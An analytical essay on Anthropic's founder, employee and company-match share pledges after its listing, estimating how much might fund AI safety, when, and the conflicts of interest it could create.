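The founders' pledges are the largest but also the least binding. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that all seven have pledged 80% of their equity. Anthropic's S-1 describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders may well mean them, but similar promises have a mixed record. Fortune (2026) notes that critics of the Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise to give away most of their wealth, complain that signers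 have been slow to follow through.

| Shares | Value at $83 a share | How firm | Reserved for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna's stake | Not disclosed | Given to a nonprofit | Unknown |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Set aside, but Anthropic controls it | None |
| Employees' pledges | About $20 billion | Pledged, with most shares not yet free to move | Employees choose |
| Company match | About $46 billion | Depends on the employees' pledges | Employees choose |
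| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | Revocable | None |

The employee figures are TechCrunch's estimates, adjusted here to the listing price. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good. The last four rows total about 18%, and the founders can revoke almost half of that.

Anthropic has mostly described uses for the money other than AI safety. It says its safety and interpretability research has commercial value as well as public benefit, so it keeps that work inside the company. The fund might instead make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups directly, with workers harmed by AI as Anthropic's main example. Dario Amodei also presented the founders' pledge as a response to inequality. According to the treasury secretary, at least one founder plans to give to Trump Accounts, a US savings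 program for children.

Employees may be more interested in AI safety, since many early hires came from effective altruism. But people in that movement also give heavily to global health and animal welfare, and the larger donation match for long-serving staff isn't evidence of which cause they will choose.

In 2026, Anthropic gave $40 million in cash to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Canelakes counts this as policy spending, separate from the charitable pledges.

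The donation program probably also helps Anthropic recruit. An early employee who planned to donate $1 million of shares could direct $4 million with the match. To compete with that, a rival without a match would have to offer the same person another $3 million to donate. An employee who wanted to keep every share would gain nothing from the match, so the program appeals most to altruists, whom the company worries about overlooking among applicants drawn by valuable stock. The effect is weaker for new recruits, who get only one matching share for each share they donate.

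Ordinary shareholders bear part of the cost of charitable giving. In *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg describes a non-cash expense for this giving in the figures Anthropic showed prospective investors. The matching shares that charities receive carry no votes.

### One founder's stake as a yearly budget

Each founder owns about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. At the listing price, one founder's pledge works out as follows:

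- 240 million shares × $83 = $19.9 billion
- 80% of that = $15.9 billion pledged
- 5% a year = about $800 million in grants
- 8% of the grants = about $64 million a year for AI safety

The 5% is roughly what US law requires a private foundation to pay out each year. The 8% is the share of its past funding that Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety, and it is only a guess at the share an AI company founder would choose.

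The founder's entire yearly budget would cover about a week of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending, and the AI safety portion would cover about fourteen hours. That spending averaged about $109 million a day in the third quarter of 2026.

If all seven founders did the same, they would give about $450 million a year to AI safety. That is only four days of Anthropic's compute spending, but more than four times what Coefficient Giving and Tallinn together gave to the field in 2024, on Longterm Wiki's figures. The pledges could easily change who pays for most safety research outside the labs, though they couldn't buy outside researchers anything like a frontier lab's computing capacity.

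These sums change with the share price. In the first three trading sessions, the stock opened as high as $111.50 and closed as low as $87.64.

### Whether the money will come too late

A donor who expects dangerous AI systems within a few years would see little value in a grant made in 2035. Most shareholders can't sell for up to 180 days after the listing, or until about mid-May 2027 at the latest. The founders may have to wait up to a year to sell some of theirs. Charities will then need time to hire people and do research.

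Funders with other money don't have to wait for this wealth to arrive. Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which funds global health charities, to $1 billion in July 2026 because it expected much more money for such work to arrive later. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said it might grow a lot, partly because "we want to spend faster in response to these trends". The same approach could bring forward AI safety grants, though this example comes from global health.

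Some observers also expect AI donors to give more quickly than earlier tycoons did. Adam Nash told Pollard that people in AI "are giving now", though he has a commercial interest in that view because he runs Daffy, a company that provides donor-advised funds to Anthropic's staff. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, thinks AI's combination of danger and promise should make its donors feel more urgency, but he also finds that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

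### Whether the field could still criticize Anthropic

The gifts also create a conflict of interest. A research group that depends on Anthropic shareholders for funding may hesitate to call the company reckless or to campaign for a law that would lower its share price, even if no donor asks it to stay quiet. A single critical report would hardly affect the share price, but the group could lose next year's grant if the report annoyed the people who award it.

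One newcomer to AI safety wrote online that a few people had complained that Open Philanthropy made it harder to argue publicly for safety policies, apparently for fear of hurting Anthropic. This is second-hand evidence from unnamed people, but the foundation's ties to Anthropic through Moskovitz and Karnofsky are close enough to make the worry reasonable.

Giving away shares doesn't remove the conflict either. The fund, the employees' pledges, the match and the founders' pledges cover about 3 billion shares, so each $1 fall in the share price takes about $3 billion from charity on paper. If pausing a new model lowered the price by 10%, charity would lose about $25 billion. A founder with no interest in personal wealth could sincerely argue that the pause would lead to too many deaths in poor countries. The Anthropic employee who resolved not to count pledged donations as a reason to stay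 evidently saw this problem.

Donors can reduce the conflict by selling early and putting the money into something unrelated to AI. A charity with $100 million in government bonds loses nothing if Anthropic's shares fall, though its staff may still feel loyal to its donors. The founders could sell almost all their shares and keep their control, because each needs to keep only 2% of the Class A shares they held at the listing to stay in the company that casts the founders' special vote.

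Having many donors should also help, because they won't all be offended by the same criticism. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, so the program has well over 2,000 participants. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to depend too heavily on one funder. That lesson came from FTX. But these donors all hold the same stock, so if it collapsed, they would all have less to give at once.

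Tallinn's public criticism of Anthropic shows that a donor can own shares in the company and still speak out, but he was already wealthy and had worried about AI for years before Anthropic existed. A young charity with one large grant is in a weaker position to criticize the company.

Anthropic has promised that the fund's shares will never pay for lobbying or political donations. This stops the company from using its largest charitable pool to buy political influence, but it also prevents the pool from funding lobbying for the legal limits on compute that Tallinn wants.

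### Whether the field can use so much money

Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that the rising value of leading US AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. If 1% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $370 million a year, several times what its two best-known funders gave in 2024. If 10% did, the field would have to find uses for $3.7 billion a year.

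Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". In AI safety, the main shortage may be experienced researchers. Suppose 1,000 of them work outside the labs and cost $200,000 each. If funding rises fivefold to $1 billion but the field can add only 500 people in a year, there will be about $667,000 for each of the 1,500 researchers. Much of the extra money could go to higher salaries or to projects that a careful funder would have turned down.

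Researchers could also spend the money on compute, which they can buy much faster than they can train colleagues. A group that can afford only small experiments today might run ones ten times as large. That would help with questions that depend on scale, provided the labs let outsiders study their models.

The evidence from 2025 suggests that the field could use at least somewhat more money. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the fund's advisers estimate how much good each additional grant would do at each organization, and Tallinn's own estimates count as well. After the 2025 round, the fund published a list of grants its advisers recommended beyond those Tallinn was funding, hoping other donors would make them. So some projects still lacked money, but a list from a $35 million round can't show whether the field could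 use a hundred times as much.

Other causes can absorb large sums more easily than AI safety research. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, spent part of 2026 arranging a larger supply of the $15 phones that recipients need to get their payments. Once it has the phones, it can pay more people. Donors in a hurry to spend billions may favour work like that, even if they joined Anthropic because of AI risk.
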